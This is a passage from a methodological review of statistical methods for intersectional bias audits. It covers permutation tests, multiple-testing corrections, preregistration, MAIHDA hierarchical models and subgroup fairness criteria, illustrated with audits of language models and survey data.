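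Suppose the four applicant cells have exactly additive means of 70, 68, 66 and 64, with 5,000 independent replies in each. The minority woman scores 6 points below the majority man, 2 points more than the larger single penalty of 4. After shuffling, all four cells average about 67, and an excess of even half a point is rare. An auditor who uses the single-attribute criterion would therefore report a highly significant intersectional effect in a model with no interaction.

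With the interaction contrast, shuffling causes the opposite error, making the test miss real interactions. Cell means of 70, 50, 40 and 20 are still additive, but shuffling mixes the large main effects into the noise and raises the standard deviation within a cell from 10 to about 21.

Shuffling gender only within each religion would preserve the effect of religion but still remove that of gender. Subtracting both effects before shuffling would work if the auditor knew their exact sizes, but the auditor has to estimate them. *Permutation tests for experimental data* notes that statisticians have not agreed on a permutation method for regressions that include such additional effects. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* (Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues, 2014) compared ten approximate methods in simulations designed for brain imaging. The Freedman–Lane procedure was one of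 the two that best combined power with control of false positives.

### The Freedman–Lane procedure

The procedure keeps the estimated main effects and randomizes only what they leave unexplained. Rahul and colleagues adapted it to test many cells at once:

1. Fit an additive model, with a coefficient for every value of every attribute and no interaction terms. This splits each score into a fitted part and a residual.
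2. Average the residuals in each cell. The size of this average is the cell's departure from additivity.
3. Create an artificial dataset. Keep every fitted part, reverse the sign of each residual with a probability of one half, and add the two back together.
4. Fit the additive model to the artificial data and recalculate the departure of every cell.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are 2,000 artificial datasets.
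6. Standardize each cell's departures by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation.
7. Record the largest standardized departure over all cells in each artificial dataset.
8. Flag a cell if its real standardized departure exceeds 95% of these maxima.

In the applicant example, the additive model predicts 61.75 for minority women, so their residuals average −0.75. Reversing the signs of about half the residuals brings that average close to zero. The gender and minority gaps remain because they are in the fitted part. The original procedure shuffles the residuals among the replies instead of reversing their signs.

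Step 6 matters because Rahul and colleagues' cells differ in size more than twentyfold. The smallest cells have standard errors over four times as large as those of the largest cells. Without standardization, small cells would produce most of the maxima, and the threshold would be too high for an interaction in a large cell to reach.

The last two steps control the family-wise error rate. If nothing interacts, the real data should resemble the artificial data, so the largest real departure exceeds the threshold in about 5% of audits. This maximum-statistic rule accounts for overlap between tests. For the four identical tests in a two-by-two table, it sets a threshold of about 1.96 standard errors, compared with 2.50 under Bonferroni.

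The rule also needs fewer artificial datasets. With 2,000 of them, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0005, which is above the Bonferroni cut-off for 375 cells, so an auditor using Bonferroni could never flag any cell.

Sign reversal assumes that residuals are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. Shuffling residuals does not require this symmetry, but it does require the noise to be equally large in every cell. Repeated calls about the same name violate independence. Reversing all of a name's residuals together addresses this, but an audit with 20 names and 20,000 calls then has only 20 signs to reverse. Ratings near the end of a scale violate symmetry, because when most answers in a cell are 1, the lowest rating, the others can only be higher. Averaging over many replies reduces this problem. Even when the assumptions hold, the procedure is approximate because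 it estimates the main effects. Still, in simulations without interactions, replacing the shuffle with sign reversal reduced the single-attribute criterion's false flags from 66 per dataset to 0.03.

If every résumé appears in all four versions, the auditor can take a simpler approach by calculating the interaction contrast within each résumé, which cancels both main effects, and then randomly reversing the signs of these contrasts.

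### Which tests belong together

Every correction depends on the number of tests, so the auditor has to decide which tests form one family. A reasonable rule is to include every test that could have produced the headline. If a significant result in any cell would lead to the claim that "the model shows intersectional bias", the family includes every cell of every attribute pair, and also every outcome, model and prompt wording. A single test named beforehand needs no correction. (Some statisticians argue that hierarchical models, which shrink noisy estimates, make such corrections unnecessary.)

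The choice of family can decide whether a result counts as significant. Vohra and Ravikiran put all 36 of their contrasts in one family, and none was significant after correction. In a family of that size, if only one p-value is small, it has to be at or below 0.0014. If they had treated each of their three domains as a family of 12, the cut-off would have been 0.0042, so a p-value of 0.003 would be significant only in the smaller family. They planned the family before collecting data, so they could not have chosen it to get a null result.

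They also included a placebo condition, in which the four candidates had names associated with the same race and gender but belonged to arbitrary groups. Any gap between these groups is a false positive, so the placebo measures the false positive rate of the whole design.

*Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) used much smaller families of tests. It compared pairs of personas that differed in sex, ethnicity or migrant type, across four models and 18 exam subjects, for a total of 720 tests. Five differences were significant before correction. The Bonferroni correction counted only the pairs within each type of persona, so it multiplied p-values by 1, 6 or 3 rather than 720, and two differences remained significant. At the 0.05 cut-off, 720 tests should produce about 36 false positives, so the tests were much stricter than their stated level, probably because the personas changed too few answers.

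Correcting separately for each model also lets false positives accumulate across models. If an auditor holds the family-wise error rate at 5% in each of 13 models, the chance of a false flag in at least one model is up to 49% when the errors are independent. *Beyond Third-Person Audits* corrects its word-level tests within each comparison but not across its nine domains, its models or its metrics, so it treats patterns across domains as descriptive. It recommends hierarchical control of the false discovery rate for future work. An auditor could apply this by testing each attribute pair as a whole, then testing individual cells only in pairs with a significant result.

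Adding many tests to a family requires only modestly more data. Going from 375 tests to 3,750 raises the Bonferroni threshold from 3.82 to 4.35 standard errors, so keeping 80% power takes about 24% more data.

With Benjamini–Hochberg, however, adding tests can make the correction too lenient, so main effects and interactions need separate families. Suppose an auditor puts 20 obvious main effects (single-attribute gaps) in the same family as 375 interaction tests. The main effects take the first 20 ranks, which raises the p-value cut-off for the first interaction from 0.00013 to 0.0027. If no interactions exist, the auditor should then expect about one false positive per audit.

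### How the comparisons change what gets flagged

Developers of educational tests face a similar problem when they look for exam questions that members of one group answer correctly less often than equally able members of another. *Beg to DIFfer* (An and Kim, 2025) describes earlier studies in which intersectional comparisons, such as high-income White against low-income Black test-takers, flagged more questions than comparisons on one attribute. The first of those studies did not correct their p-values.

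Comparing combined groups can produce more flags even when no more questions are biased, because it requires more tests. Two income levels and three racial groups allow 4 comparisons on a single attribute and 15 between combined groups. For a 20-question exam, that is 80 single-attribute tests or 300 combined-group tests. Without correction, a 0.05 cut-off would produce about 4 false flags in the 80 tests and about 15 in the 300.

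A real effect of one attribute can also appear in comparisons of another. An and Kim simulated 1,000 test-takers and made one question easier for those with high incomes, with no effect of race. When most high-income test-takers belonged to one race, comparisons by race often flagged that question too. An and Kim call this signal interference. Many audits of language models avoid it by drawing attributes independently.

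The comparison between high-income White and low-income Black test-takers also flagged the question, which An and Kim count as an error. The two groups do differ on that question because they differ in income, so the mistake is to call the difference intersectional. Correcting for multiple testing does not prevent this mistake, because comparing two cells does not test for an interaction.

Their remedy uses the same principle as Freedman–Lane. They simulate new answers from a fitted model that preserves the income effect, then use them to set the threshold for the other comparisons. This works only if they name income as the source of the effect beforehand. When they kept only the simulations in which income was significant, the estimated income effect was too large and the test became too strict. In separate simulations without any biased question, they compared each p-value with the smallest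 p-value from each simulated dataset. This held the family-wise error rate near 5%, while Bonferroni's fell further below 5% as the groups overlapped more.

### Unreported choices and preregistration

No correction can account for tests that an auditor ran but did not report. An auditor who tries five prompt wordings and four ways of handling refusals has 20 possible analyses. If the errors in these analyses were independent, at least one analysis would be significant at the 5% level by chance in 64% of audits.

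Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether language models show anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to drift toward a number seen earlier. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong reverse anchoring across 2,430 combinations of model, prompt, question and analysis. A researcher could pick three models that agree and present them as a robustness check. The cost of recruiting participants limits this kind of search in research with people, but another run of a language model costs very little.

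Preregistration means publishing the hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting the data. In Vaccaro's template, researchers state the exact model version, the full prompt, the sampling settings and how they will treat refusals. They also report how many prompts and models they tried while designing the study. A researcher can legitimately try 15 prompts, but readers need to know the number because the final prompt may have given the expected answer by chance.

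Rahul and colleagues' benchmark shows how preregistration helps readers. Rounding answers to whole numbers creates a few real interactions, so their main score does not count flags in the most affected cells as false alarms. They report that their method gave a false alarm in 20% of rounded datasets by this score, and in 40% without the exception, which their preregistration had not mentioned.

Preregistration is weaker when the model is already available, because a researcher can run the whole experiment before registering it. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, propose registering the analysis and then running it on the first eligible model released afterward. They tested this with 11 prompt configurations and 20 models on two tasks where the true effect was zero: spotting AI-written text among peer reviews from 2020,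 and judging which of two days' food diaries had fewer calories. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, the effect did not appear on the next model in 73.9% of cases for the reviews and 72.7% for the diaries.

The diary result is weaker than it looks. Thomas and colleagues counted a false effect whenever a model chose the second day in at least 53% of 100 pairs. If the true rate is 50%, independent samples of 100 reach 53% about 31% of the time, so about 69% of false effects would disappear on the next model by chance alone. The review result does not have this problem, because any review labelled as AI-written is an error. The protocol best suits claims about language models in general. An auditor of one particular model has to confirm the finding on that model, with new names and templates.

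### Staged testing in *Biases in the Blind Spot*

Some auditors also analyze their data several times while collecting it. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search for factors that influence a model's decisions but do not appear among its stated reasons. One language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests factors, such as gender, religion or formal writing. A second model writes two versions of each application that differ in one factor, and the audited model accepts or rejects each version. The researchers tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions.

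They used McNemar's test, which counts only the applications whose two versions received different decisions. If b applications succeeded only in the first version and c only in the second, the test statistic is

(b − c) / √(b + c)

In university admissions, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted the female version of an application 4.3 percentage points more often than the male version across 1,290 applications (p = 0.00012). These figures imply that the two versions received different decisions in about 208 cases, with roughly 132 favouring the female version and 76 the male one. Without a gender effect, the split would be close to even.

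Each run tested between 30 and 190 factors, so the Bonferroni correction lowered the cut-off to between 0.0016 and 0.0003. The researchers also checked the results after each batch of applications. Checking five times at an uncorrected 0.05 cut-off would raise the false positive rate to about 14%, so they used O'Brien–Fleming alpha spending, which permits an early stop only when the evidence is very strong. With 50 factors, the final threshold is 3.29 standard errors. Earlier thresholds equal this value divided by the square root of the share of applications used so far, which is 6.6 standard errors after a quarter of the data and 4.7 after half.

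The search also dropped factors that had less than a 1% chance of becoming significant. These factors still counted in the Bonferroni correction, so dropping them did not raise the family-wise error rate. Together, the two stopping rules saved about a third of the model calls.

The search found 52 biases at a significance cut-off of 0.0016, but only 35 of their 95% confidence intervals exclude zero, even though that corresponds to a much looser cut-off of 0.05. This happens because the intervals come from the Agresti–Caffo method, which is meant for two independent groups. It treats differences in quality between applicants as noise, even though the paired design cancels them. For Gemini's gender effect, the published interval runs from 1.0 to 7.6 percentage points, while a paired interval would run from about 2.1 to 6.5. Paired intervals should exclude zero for all 52 biases, so the 17 published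 intervals that include zero are not evidence of chance findings.

Strict tests remove borderline results, which reduces the number of findings but not the estimated size of those that remain. As with any underpowered test, the estimates that pass tend to be too large, and stopping early when an effect looks strong inflates them further. So removing borderline results doesn't justify Arcuschin and colleagues' description of their effect sizes as lower bounds, though they give it as the reason.

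The correction applied separately to each of the 21 combinations of model and task, so about one combination could be expected to contain a false positive. But chance is unlikely to explain most of the 52 findings. Across six of the models, all 22 gender biases favoured women and all 21 racial or ethnic biases favoured minorities, while false positives would point in both directions. Many of these findings are near-duplicates, such as gender signalled by a pronoun and by a first name, so they are not 43 independent pieces of evidence.

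The search changes one factor at a time, so none of the 52 findings is an interaction. Testing every pair of 50 factors would require 1,225 tests, four versions of each application instead of two, and a Bonferroni cut-off of 0.00004.

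## Hierarchical models that pool information across groups

A hierarchical model changes the cells' estimates, whereas a correction for multiple testing changes only which cells count as significant. The model treats the cells' departures from additivity as draws from one common distribution and pulls each estimated departure toward zero, more strongly when the cell has little data. Statisticians call this partial pooling, or shrinkage.

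### How far an estimate shrinks

Suppose an auditor has a table with many cells and has calculated how far each cell's mean lies from its additive prediction. These raw departures vary partly because the true departures vary, with variance τ², and partly because of sampling noise, with variance σ²/n for a cell of n independent replies. The model multiplies each raw departure by

weight = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

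It estimates τ² from the variation that noise can't explain. If cells of 25 replies have raw departures with a variance of 5, and σ² is 100 as in the applicant example, noise accounts for 100/25 = 4 and τ² is about 1. A raw departure of −3 then shrinks as follows:

| | 25 replies in the cell | 400 replies in the cell |
|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Pooled estimate | −0.6 | −2.4 |
| Raw departure needed for a flag, pooled | 8.8 | 1.1 |
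| Raw departure needed for a flag, Bonferroni with 375 cells | 7.6 | 1.9 |

The last two rows compare pooling with a conventional correction. Pooling multiplies the estimate by the weight but the standard error only by the square root of the weight, so the estimate shrinks more than its uncertainty. With 25 replies, a raw departure has to exceed 4.4 standard errors before the pooled 95% interval excludes zero, which is stricter than Bonferroni for 375 cells. With 400 replies, 2.2 standard errors are enough. The formula for this pooled threshold does not include the number of cells.

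*A tutorial for conducting intersectional multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity* (Evans, Leckie and colleagues, 2024) uses a simulated survey of 33,000 people across 384 combinations of sex, race, education, income and age. Some combinations have fewer than 10 people. The raw group means of a blood-sugar measure range from 23.5 to 53.8, and pooling narrows this range to between 34.2 and 48.1.

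### MAIHDA step by step

The tutorial teaches MAIHDA, short for multilevel analysis of individual heterogeneity and discriminatory accuracy. Social epidemiologists developed this version of the hierarchical model for intersectional data, and it has since spread to education and criminology. An analysis has four steps:

1. Fit a model with cell effects only: outcome = overall mean + cell effect + individual residual. The cell effects are random effects with a common variance.
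2. Calculate the variance partition coefficient, which is the variance between cells divided by the total variance. It measures how much of the variation in outcomes lies between groups, whether or not the attributes interact.
3. Add a main effect for every attribute and fit the model again. The cell effects now measure departures from additivity. The proportional change in variance is the share of the between-cell variance that the main effects have removed.
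4. Calculate a 95% interval for each remaining cell effect, and read those that exclude zero as interactions.

*The Statistical Advantages of Multilevel Analysis of Individual Heterogeneity and Discriminatory Accuracy* (Leckie, Bell and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with an earlier analysis of reading scores from 5,451 German students. Crossing gender, immigrant background, parents' education and parents' occupation gave 40 cells. The variance was 1,698 between cells and 9,012 within them, so 16% of the total lay between cells (the variance partition coefficient). Adding main effects cut the between-cell variance to 144, a proportional change of about 91%. Only one of the 40 cells departed significantly from the additive prediction. Native girls whose parents had a university entrance certificate and the highest-status occupations scored about 15 points above it.

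The same data show why it matters which value a model shrinks estimates toward. Fourteen native boys had parents with high-status occupations but no university entrance certificate, and their raw mean was 463. The model with only cell effects shrank this toward the overall mean of 478, giving an estimate of 468. The second model shrank it toward 505, the value the main effects predicted for these boys. It gave the raw mean a weight of only 0.18, so its estimate was 497.

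The variance partition coefficient needs care in an audit because the auditor partly chooses the variance within cells by setting the temperature and the range of templates. With a between-cell variance of 10, the coefficient is 9% if the standard deviation within cells is 10 points and 29% if it is 5, although the gaps between groups are identical. According to Leckie and colleagues, the coefficient is between 1% and 20% in most applications, but those applications study people, whose differences the researcher can't control.

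A high proportional change in variance can also hide a large interaction in one cell. In the earlier five-by-five table, one cell is 10 points below the additive baseline. If the fitted main effects have a variance of 40 across cells, the proportional change is about 91%, the same as for the German students.

### The argument that pooling replaces corrections

Gelman, Hill and Yajima (2012) argue in *Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons* that a suitable hierarchical model makes most corrections unnecessary.

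They start from the premise that true effects are never exactly zero. If they are right, false positives in the strict sense are impossible, and the errors worth preventing are claims with the wrong sign or a badly wrong size. Their premise is mostly plausible for language models, since rounding alone creates small departures from additivity. But exact zeros do occur, as in the tied rankings in Vohra and Ravikiran's audit. A developer could also reasonably object to being accused of discrimination over an interaction of 0.01 points, even if the true value is not zero.

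They also argue that the groups are related, so estimating each one separately discards information. In their main example, eight sites ran the same programme for premature infants, and the results from seven sites help estimate the effect at the eighth. The cells of an audit are related too, because they share attributes and come from one model. It is less certain that their departures follow a single bell curve, because a model with a stereotype about one group may have one large departure and hundreds near zero.

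When two groups have equal standard errors, pooling multiplies the ratio of their estimated difference to its standard error by the square root of the weight given to each group's own estimate. That factor is always below 1, so a pooled comparison is less likely to be significant.

The size of this adjustment depends on the data. Pooling is strong when groups barely differ, because τ² is small, and it changes little when they differ a lot. Bonferroni applies the same cut-off in both cases. Gelman and colleagues show this with average mathematics scores for American states, which differ clearly. Their model gave more confident conclusions about pairs of states than the false discovery rate correction in official use.

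"Why We (Usually) Don't Have to Worry About Multiple Comparisons" compares separate estimates with a hierarchical model on simulated data. The simulation is modelled on a study of exam coaching in eight schools, which gives 28 pairwise comparisons. The true effects had a standard deviation of 5 points, and the standard errors of the eight estimates ranged from 9 to 18. With separate estimates, 7% of comparisons were significant, and only 63% of those had the right sign. With the hierarchical model, 0.5% were significant, and 89% of those had the right sign. At least one comparison was significant in 47% of datasets with separate estimates and in 5% with the hierarchical model.

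This reliability comes with fewer correct claims. Multiplying the figures gives correct claims in 4.4% of comparisons for separate estimates and 0.45% for pooling, about a tenfold difference, though separate estimates also produced far more wrong claims. The paper says early on that pooling does not reduce power as many traditional corrections do, but later acknowledges that more reliable comparisons mean fewer confident claims.

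The simulation also drew its true effects from a bell curve, as the model assumes. Gelman states this condition in a later post, *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016), where the calculations assume that the prior distribution and the data model are correct. Another blog post, *Gelman recognizes his error-statistical (Bayesian) foundations* (2014), quotes him as saying that he now spends much of his time worrying about multiple comparisons, and connects this to his work with Eric Loken on the many analyses a researcher could have run. The two positions are compatible because pooling adjusts for the cells inside a model but not for prompts and outcomes that the auditor tried and left out.

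### What happens when the assumptions fail

Bell, Holman and Jones (2019), in *Using Shrinkage in Multilevel Models to Understand Intersectionality*, tested the claim on data that broke the assumptions. They crossed six income levels, two sexes, six ethnicities and four age groups to get 288 cells, and simulated 100 datasets for each scenario and sample size. The table gives the average share of cells that each analysis wrongly flagged:

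| Effects in the data | Analysis | 1,000 people | 10,000 people | 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Separate estimate for each cell | 5.2% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| None | Cell effects only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Income | Cell effects only | 1.2% | 3.6% | 2.1% |
| Income | Cell effects and income | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Income, and an interaction of income with age | Cell effects, income and age | 0.005% | 0.4% | 1.8% |

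The third row shows why interactions should not be read from the first MAIHDA model. The income effect inflates the variance between cells, which weakens the shrinkage in every cell. Adding income to the model solves this, but the last row shows the same problem with a real interaction, which lowered scores by one standard deviation in a single combination of income and age, or 12 of the 288 cells. Those cells raise the estimate of τ², so the other cells shrink less.

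The weight formula gives nearly the same false positive rate as the simulation. With 10,000 people, the interaction adds a variance of about 0.027 between cells, in units where σ² is 1, and sampling noise has a variance of about 0.029. The weight is therefore close to a half for all cells, whereas it would be near zero without the interaction. An unaffected cell then needs a raw departure of only 2.8 standard errors to be flagged, which happens by chance in about 0.5% of cells, compared with 0.4% in the simulation.

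More data makes this worse, because the weights approach 1 and the model behaves more like a set of uncorrected tests. With 100,000 people, a false-flag rate of 1.8% across 288 cells gives about five false flags per dataset, and every dataset had at least one. So MAIHDA does not control the family-wise error rate once a real interaction exists. (Rahul and colleagues found that it also produced false flags on language models' answers.) But the flagged departures can be very small. In a cell of 350 people, about a ninth of a standard deviation is enough to trigger a flag, so an auditor who also requires a minimum departure would drop many of these flags.

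Bell and colleagues still prefer the hierarchical model to separate estimates, which wrongly flag about 5% of cells at every sample size. They suggest adding all two-way interactions as ordinary coefficients, then all three-way ones, and stopping when no variance remains between cells. They acknowledge that ordinary coefficients aren't shrunk toward zero. Six attributes with five values each form 15 pairs with 16 coefficients per pair, or 240 two-way coefficients in total, so the multiple-testing problem returns.

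### Accuracy on average and the price for one cell

Most of the literature on MAIHDA judges it by how closely it estimates each group's mean, which is a different goal from detecting interactions. Leckie and colleagues derive the answer with formulas instead of simulations. For one cell, let d be the true departure from additivity and R the weight. The expected squared errors are

raw mean: σ²/n

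pooled mean: R² × σ²/n + (1 − R)² × d²

The raw mean is right on average but noisy. Pooling makes the estimate much less noisy but biases it toward the additive prediction by (1 − R) × d. In their example, a cell has 10 people, 15% of the variance lies between cells, and main effects account for 90% of that. R is then 0.15, and the pooled mean's variance is about 98% lower than the raw mean's.

They conclude that means from the model with main effects are the most accurate, especially when cells are small, groups differ little and most differences are additive. This assumes that the model generated the data, which they defend by noting that main effects explain 60% to 95% of between-group variation in most applications. But if the assumption holds and the variances are known, the pooled mean has the smallest average squared error of any estimate by construction. The derivation is useful for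 showing how large the advantage is when the model is right, but it can't show that the model is right for a particular audit.

Pooling can also be more accurate on average but less accurate for the cells with the largest departures, which auditors most want to find. Setting the two errors equal shows that the raw mean is more accurate whenever d² exceeds τ² × (1 + R)/R. With τ² = 1 and 25 replies, this happens when the true departure is more than about 2.4 points in either direction. If departures are normally distributed, only about 1 cell in 70 is that extreme. For a cell with a true departure of −3, the pooled estimate averages −0.6, and its interval excludes zero in only about 0.2% of audits. With 400 replies, the estimate averages −2.4 and the interval almost always excludes zero.

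Real interactions in small cells therefore shrink the most. In a population survey, those cells usually contain people with several marginalised identities, the same people the method is meant to make visible. An auditor of a language model can avoid this uneven shrinkage by generating the same number of replies for every cell. The weights are then equal, so pooling changes the size of the departures but not their order.

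Mahendran, Lizotte and Bauer (2022), in *Quantitative methods for descriptive intersectional analysis with binary health outcomes*, compared seven methods on simulated yes-or-no outcomes across 192 cells. They also tested a main-effects regression, which assumes no interactions, although the data contained some. With 2,000 or 5,000 people, MAIHDA was the most accurate realistic method that allows interactions, but it was no more accurate than the main-effects regression. With 50,000 people, about 260 per cell, both MAIHDA and the plain cell rates were more accurate than the main-effects regression.

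In the small samples, MAIHDA shrank the cell effects so heavily that the two models made nearly the same predictions. For an outcome affecting about 15% of 2,000 people, the typical variance of plain cell rates was 30 times that of MAIHDA's estimates. In the worst cells, MAIHDA's bias was about five times that of the plain rates, and this bias barely fell when the sample grew to 5,000. Good accuracy in a small audit is therefore not evidence that the model can find interactions.

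### Do the remaining cell effects measure interactions?

In *Math versus meaning in MAIHDA*, Lizotte, Mahendran and colleagues (2020) ask whether the statistics match the theory. As their critics restate it, their objection is to the baseline. An ordinary regression weights people equally, so large groups dominate its estimate of, say, the gender gap. MAIHDA's main effects can instead describe an artificial population in which every cell is the same size. Lizotte and colleagues argue that if few people resemble that population, departures from it don't meaningfully measure intersectional effects.

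In one simulation from this dispute, two attributes each raise an outcome by 1, and having both adds 1 more. Each attribute applies to 70% of people. An ordinary regression without the interaction estimates the effect of either attribute at 1.7, because 70% of the people who have it also have the other. MAIHDA estimates it at 1.5, the value it would have if half of them did. The two methods therefore also differ in how far they find each of the four combinations departs from the additive prediction.

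Evans, Leckie and Merlo (2020), in *Multilevel versus Single-Level Regression for the Analysis of Multilevel Information*, reply that MAIHDA weights cells by how precisely the data measure them, which usually gives a result between the two extremes. They also argue that a baseline dominated by the majority erases small groups, making it a poor starting point for intersectional research. When they reanalysed body mass index in 382 groups, forcing the main effects to match those of an ordinary regression, the two sets of cell effects correlated at 0.98. The correlation was 0.87 in the simulation, where the groups were large and differed far more.

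The reply shows that the choice of baseline made little difference in one realistic dataset, but it does not show that one baseline is correct. The choice matters little for an audit with equal cells, because every weighting gives the same main effects. It matters more if the auditor wants to describe harm to a model's actual users, whose identities are not evenly distributed.

Evans and colleagues also accept that cell effects count as interactions only if no relevant variable is missing. Assigning identities at random helps, but the social class a name suggests, or the name's rarity, can still affect the result. With three or more attributes, a cell effect also combines interactions of every order, as the older minority woman's 7-point shortfall did.

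Wilkes and Karimi raised a different objection in 2024, which *Clarifications on the Intersectional MAIHDA Approach* (Evans, Borrell and colleagues, 2024) quotes at length. Wilkes and Karimi call it "tautological" to define the cells by gender and race and then enter gender and race again to explain the differences between cells. They suspect collinearity, meaning that the model contains the same information twice and can't divide the effect between the two copies. They regard the sharp fall in between-cell variance after adding main effects as a "red flag", and prefer ordinary regressions with fixed interaction terms.

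Evans and colleagues answer by comparing cells to neighbourhoods. A model of people in neighbourhoods can include both a random effect for each neighbourhood and its level of air pollution. Pollution explains some of the differences between neighbourhoods, and the random effects capture the rest. Gender and race are properties of a cell in the same way. A sharp fall in variance means that most of the inequality is additive.

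The reply is convincing on collinearity. If every cell had its own unrestricted coefficient, adding main effects would leave no unique solution. The model avoids this by requiring the cell effects to vary around zero, which assigns as much as possible to the main effects. Fixed interaction terms are still better in a small design. A two-by-two table has four cells, and the baseline and main effects take up three coefficients. That leaves one independent departure from additivity, which is far too little to estimate τ². The interaction contrast uses the same information without needing τ².

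Evans and colleagues also note that the team behind the earlier critique later recommended MAIHDA for small samples. That recommendation, made in the 2022 comparison, concerns the accuracy of estimated group means. The comparison still describes the intersectional interpretation of the fixed and random effects as contested.

### Methods built for machine-learning evaluation

Researchers who evaluate machine-learning systems have developed similar tools. Foulds and colleagues later developed a Bayesian version of their largest-gap metric, which predicts each group's outcome rate from its attributes and calculates the gap from those predictions. This prevents one unusual count in a tiny group from determining the largest gap, but the metric still doesn't measure an interaction.

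*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) also pools information across groups, with the aim of getting reliable estimates for groups with fewer than 25 cases. It models a system's performance in each group as a function of the group's attributes and tests whether a simpler set of terms fits the data. An auditor could use such a test to check whether main effects alone are adequate. Because it is a single test for any interaction, it needs no correction for the number of cells, but it doesn't identify the cell responsible.

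*Size-Adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (2025) estimates each group separately instead of pooling. It uses a normal approximation for large groups and a Bayesian interval based on the group's own counts for small ones. For example, under a uniform prior, if a model accepts 4 of 5 applicants in a group, the 95% interval for the true acceptance rate runs from 36% to 96%. With 80 of 100 accepted, it runs from about 71% to 87%. The method does not shrink a small group's estimate toward an additive prediction, so it does not bias a real interaction there toward zero, but the interval may be too wide to be useful. The test is for gaps in outcome rates, so main effects alone can produce a significant result.

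Pooling helps auditors most when they can't collect more data. When another thousand replies cost a few dollars, auditors with a wide interval often have reason to collect them.

### Specifying the model for an audit

The standard MAIHDA model has one outcome per person. An audit also needs the random effects for names and templates that an ordinary mixed-effects model would include:

score = baseline + main effects + cell effects + name + template + (template × attributes) + (template × cell) + noise

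The cell effects are the pooled interactions. In a balanced design, the noise in the weight formula is no longer σ²/n but approximately

name variance ÷ names per cell + template-by-cell variance ÷ templates + remaining variance ÷ calls per cell

Leaving out the name effect almost eliminates the shrinkage. With five names and 5,000 calls per cell, a name variance of 5, a remaining variance of 95 and no variation between templates, the noise variance is 5/5 + 95/5,000 = 1.02. If τ² = 1, the weight is about 0.5. A model without names would use a noise variance of 100/5,000 = 0.02 and treat differences between names as differences between cells. It would estimate τ² at about 2 and use a weight of 0.99. If the attributes did not interact, it would still flag roughly three-quarters of the cells.

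In audits with many attributes, most full combinations would have few replies or none, so the model needs a different set of cell effects. With six attributes of five values each, the auditor can give each of the 375 pairwise cells a random effect, with a separate variance for each of the 15 pairs of attributes. A strong interaction between gender and religion then weakens shrinkage only within that pair. This reduces the problem Bell and colleagues found, without adding 240 unpooled coefficients.

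Standard software sometimes estimates τ² as exactly zero, which sets every weight and every estimated interaction to zero. In the eight-schools study, zero was the most likely value, but the data were also compatible with larger ones. A Bayesian analysis averages over the plausible values of τ², so its results reflect this uncertainty. With few cells, the results depend noticeably on the prior for τ, so the auditor should fix that prior beforehand and report the results under at least one alternative. For yes-or-no outcomes, the usual logistic version measures departures in log-odds, so its cell effects can have the opposite sign from interactions in probability.

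When simulating the audit beforehand, the auditor should include runs with one planted interaction, because Bell and colleagues found false flags in that case. These runs show how much the model shrinks the planted effect and how many other cells it flags. If those false flags are too frequent for a public accusation, the auditor can use the maximum-statistic rule to decide which cells to name, and publish the raw and pooled estimates of each departure side by side.

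## Searching for unnamed subgroups and confirming what is found

An auditor who tests 375 pairwise cells can list them all before collecting any data. But the group a model treats worst may not be on that list, such as women over 60 from any of three religions. To look for such groups, the auditor can define subgroups by any non-empty set of values on each attribute. Five values have 31 non-empty subsets, so six attributes with five values each define 31⁶ subgroups, or about 890 million.

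The search needs some limit because any imperfect model is unfair to one group, the people it gets wrong. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) makes this point and therefore considers only groups that a simple rule on the attributes can define.

### Auditing as a prediction problem

Kearns and colleagues imagine a population split evenly by race and gender, and a model that accepts all Black men and white women and rejects everyone else. It accepts half of men, women, Black people and white people, so it looks fair on each attribute, yet it rejects every Black woman. The interaction is −200 percentage points, the largest possible in magnitude for a two-by-two table.

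Their criterion, subgroup fairness, weights each group's gap from the overall rate by the group's share of the population. For Black women this weighted gap is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. A model fails if any group's weighted gap exceeds a tolerance that the auditor sets.

To find such a group without checking every group, the auditor can try to predict the model's decisions from the attributes alone. In the example, the rule "rejected if a Black woman, otherwise accepted" is right 75% of the time, while guessing is right 50%. Kearns and colleagues prove that when a model accepts half of all applicants, any rule that beats guessing by some margin identifies a group whose weighted gap is at least half that margin. Here the margin is 0.25 and the weighted gap is 0.125. Conversely, any group with a large weighted gap provides a rule that beats guessing.

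Under standard assumptions in complexity theory, no polynomial-time algorithm finds the best rule on every dataset, even if the groups are plain combinations of yes-or-no attributes. Ordinary learning methods often work anyway, and Kearns and colleagues used linear regression to audit a crime dataset with 18 protected attributes. But a regression on race and gender would miss the pattern in their own example, because neither attribute alone predicts the decisions and both coefficients are zero. To detect it, the auditor would have to add the product of the two attributes as a predictor.

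### The cost of weighting by size

Weighting each group's gap by the group's share of the sample reduces the noise from small groups. In an audit with 10,000 replies, the acceptance rate for a group with 100 of them has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points. Multiplying by the group's 1% share reduces that to at most 0.05 points. One sample can therefore give accurate weighted gaps for all groups at once, and the sample size needed grows with the number of attributes rather than the far larger number of groups.

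Like Foulds and colleagues, Himmelreich and colleagues object that the weight lowers the standard for small groups. No gap can exceed 1, so with a tolerance of 0.01, a group that makes up less than 1% of the data can never fail the criterion, even if the model is wrong about every member of the group and right about everyone else. If the 2,592 groups in their European example were equal in size, each would make up about 0.04% of the data, and the criterion would protect none of them. Even a pairwise cell with 4% of the replies would fail only if its gap exceeded 25 percentage points.

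The weight can also discourage data collection. Suppose a model is right for 15% of a group and 85% of people overall. The weighted gap is 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 if the group makes up 1% of the data, but 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 if it makes up 20%. A developer could pass the test by collecting less data about the group.

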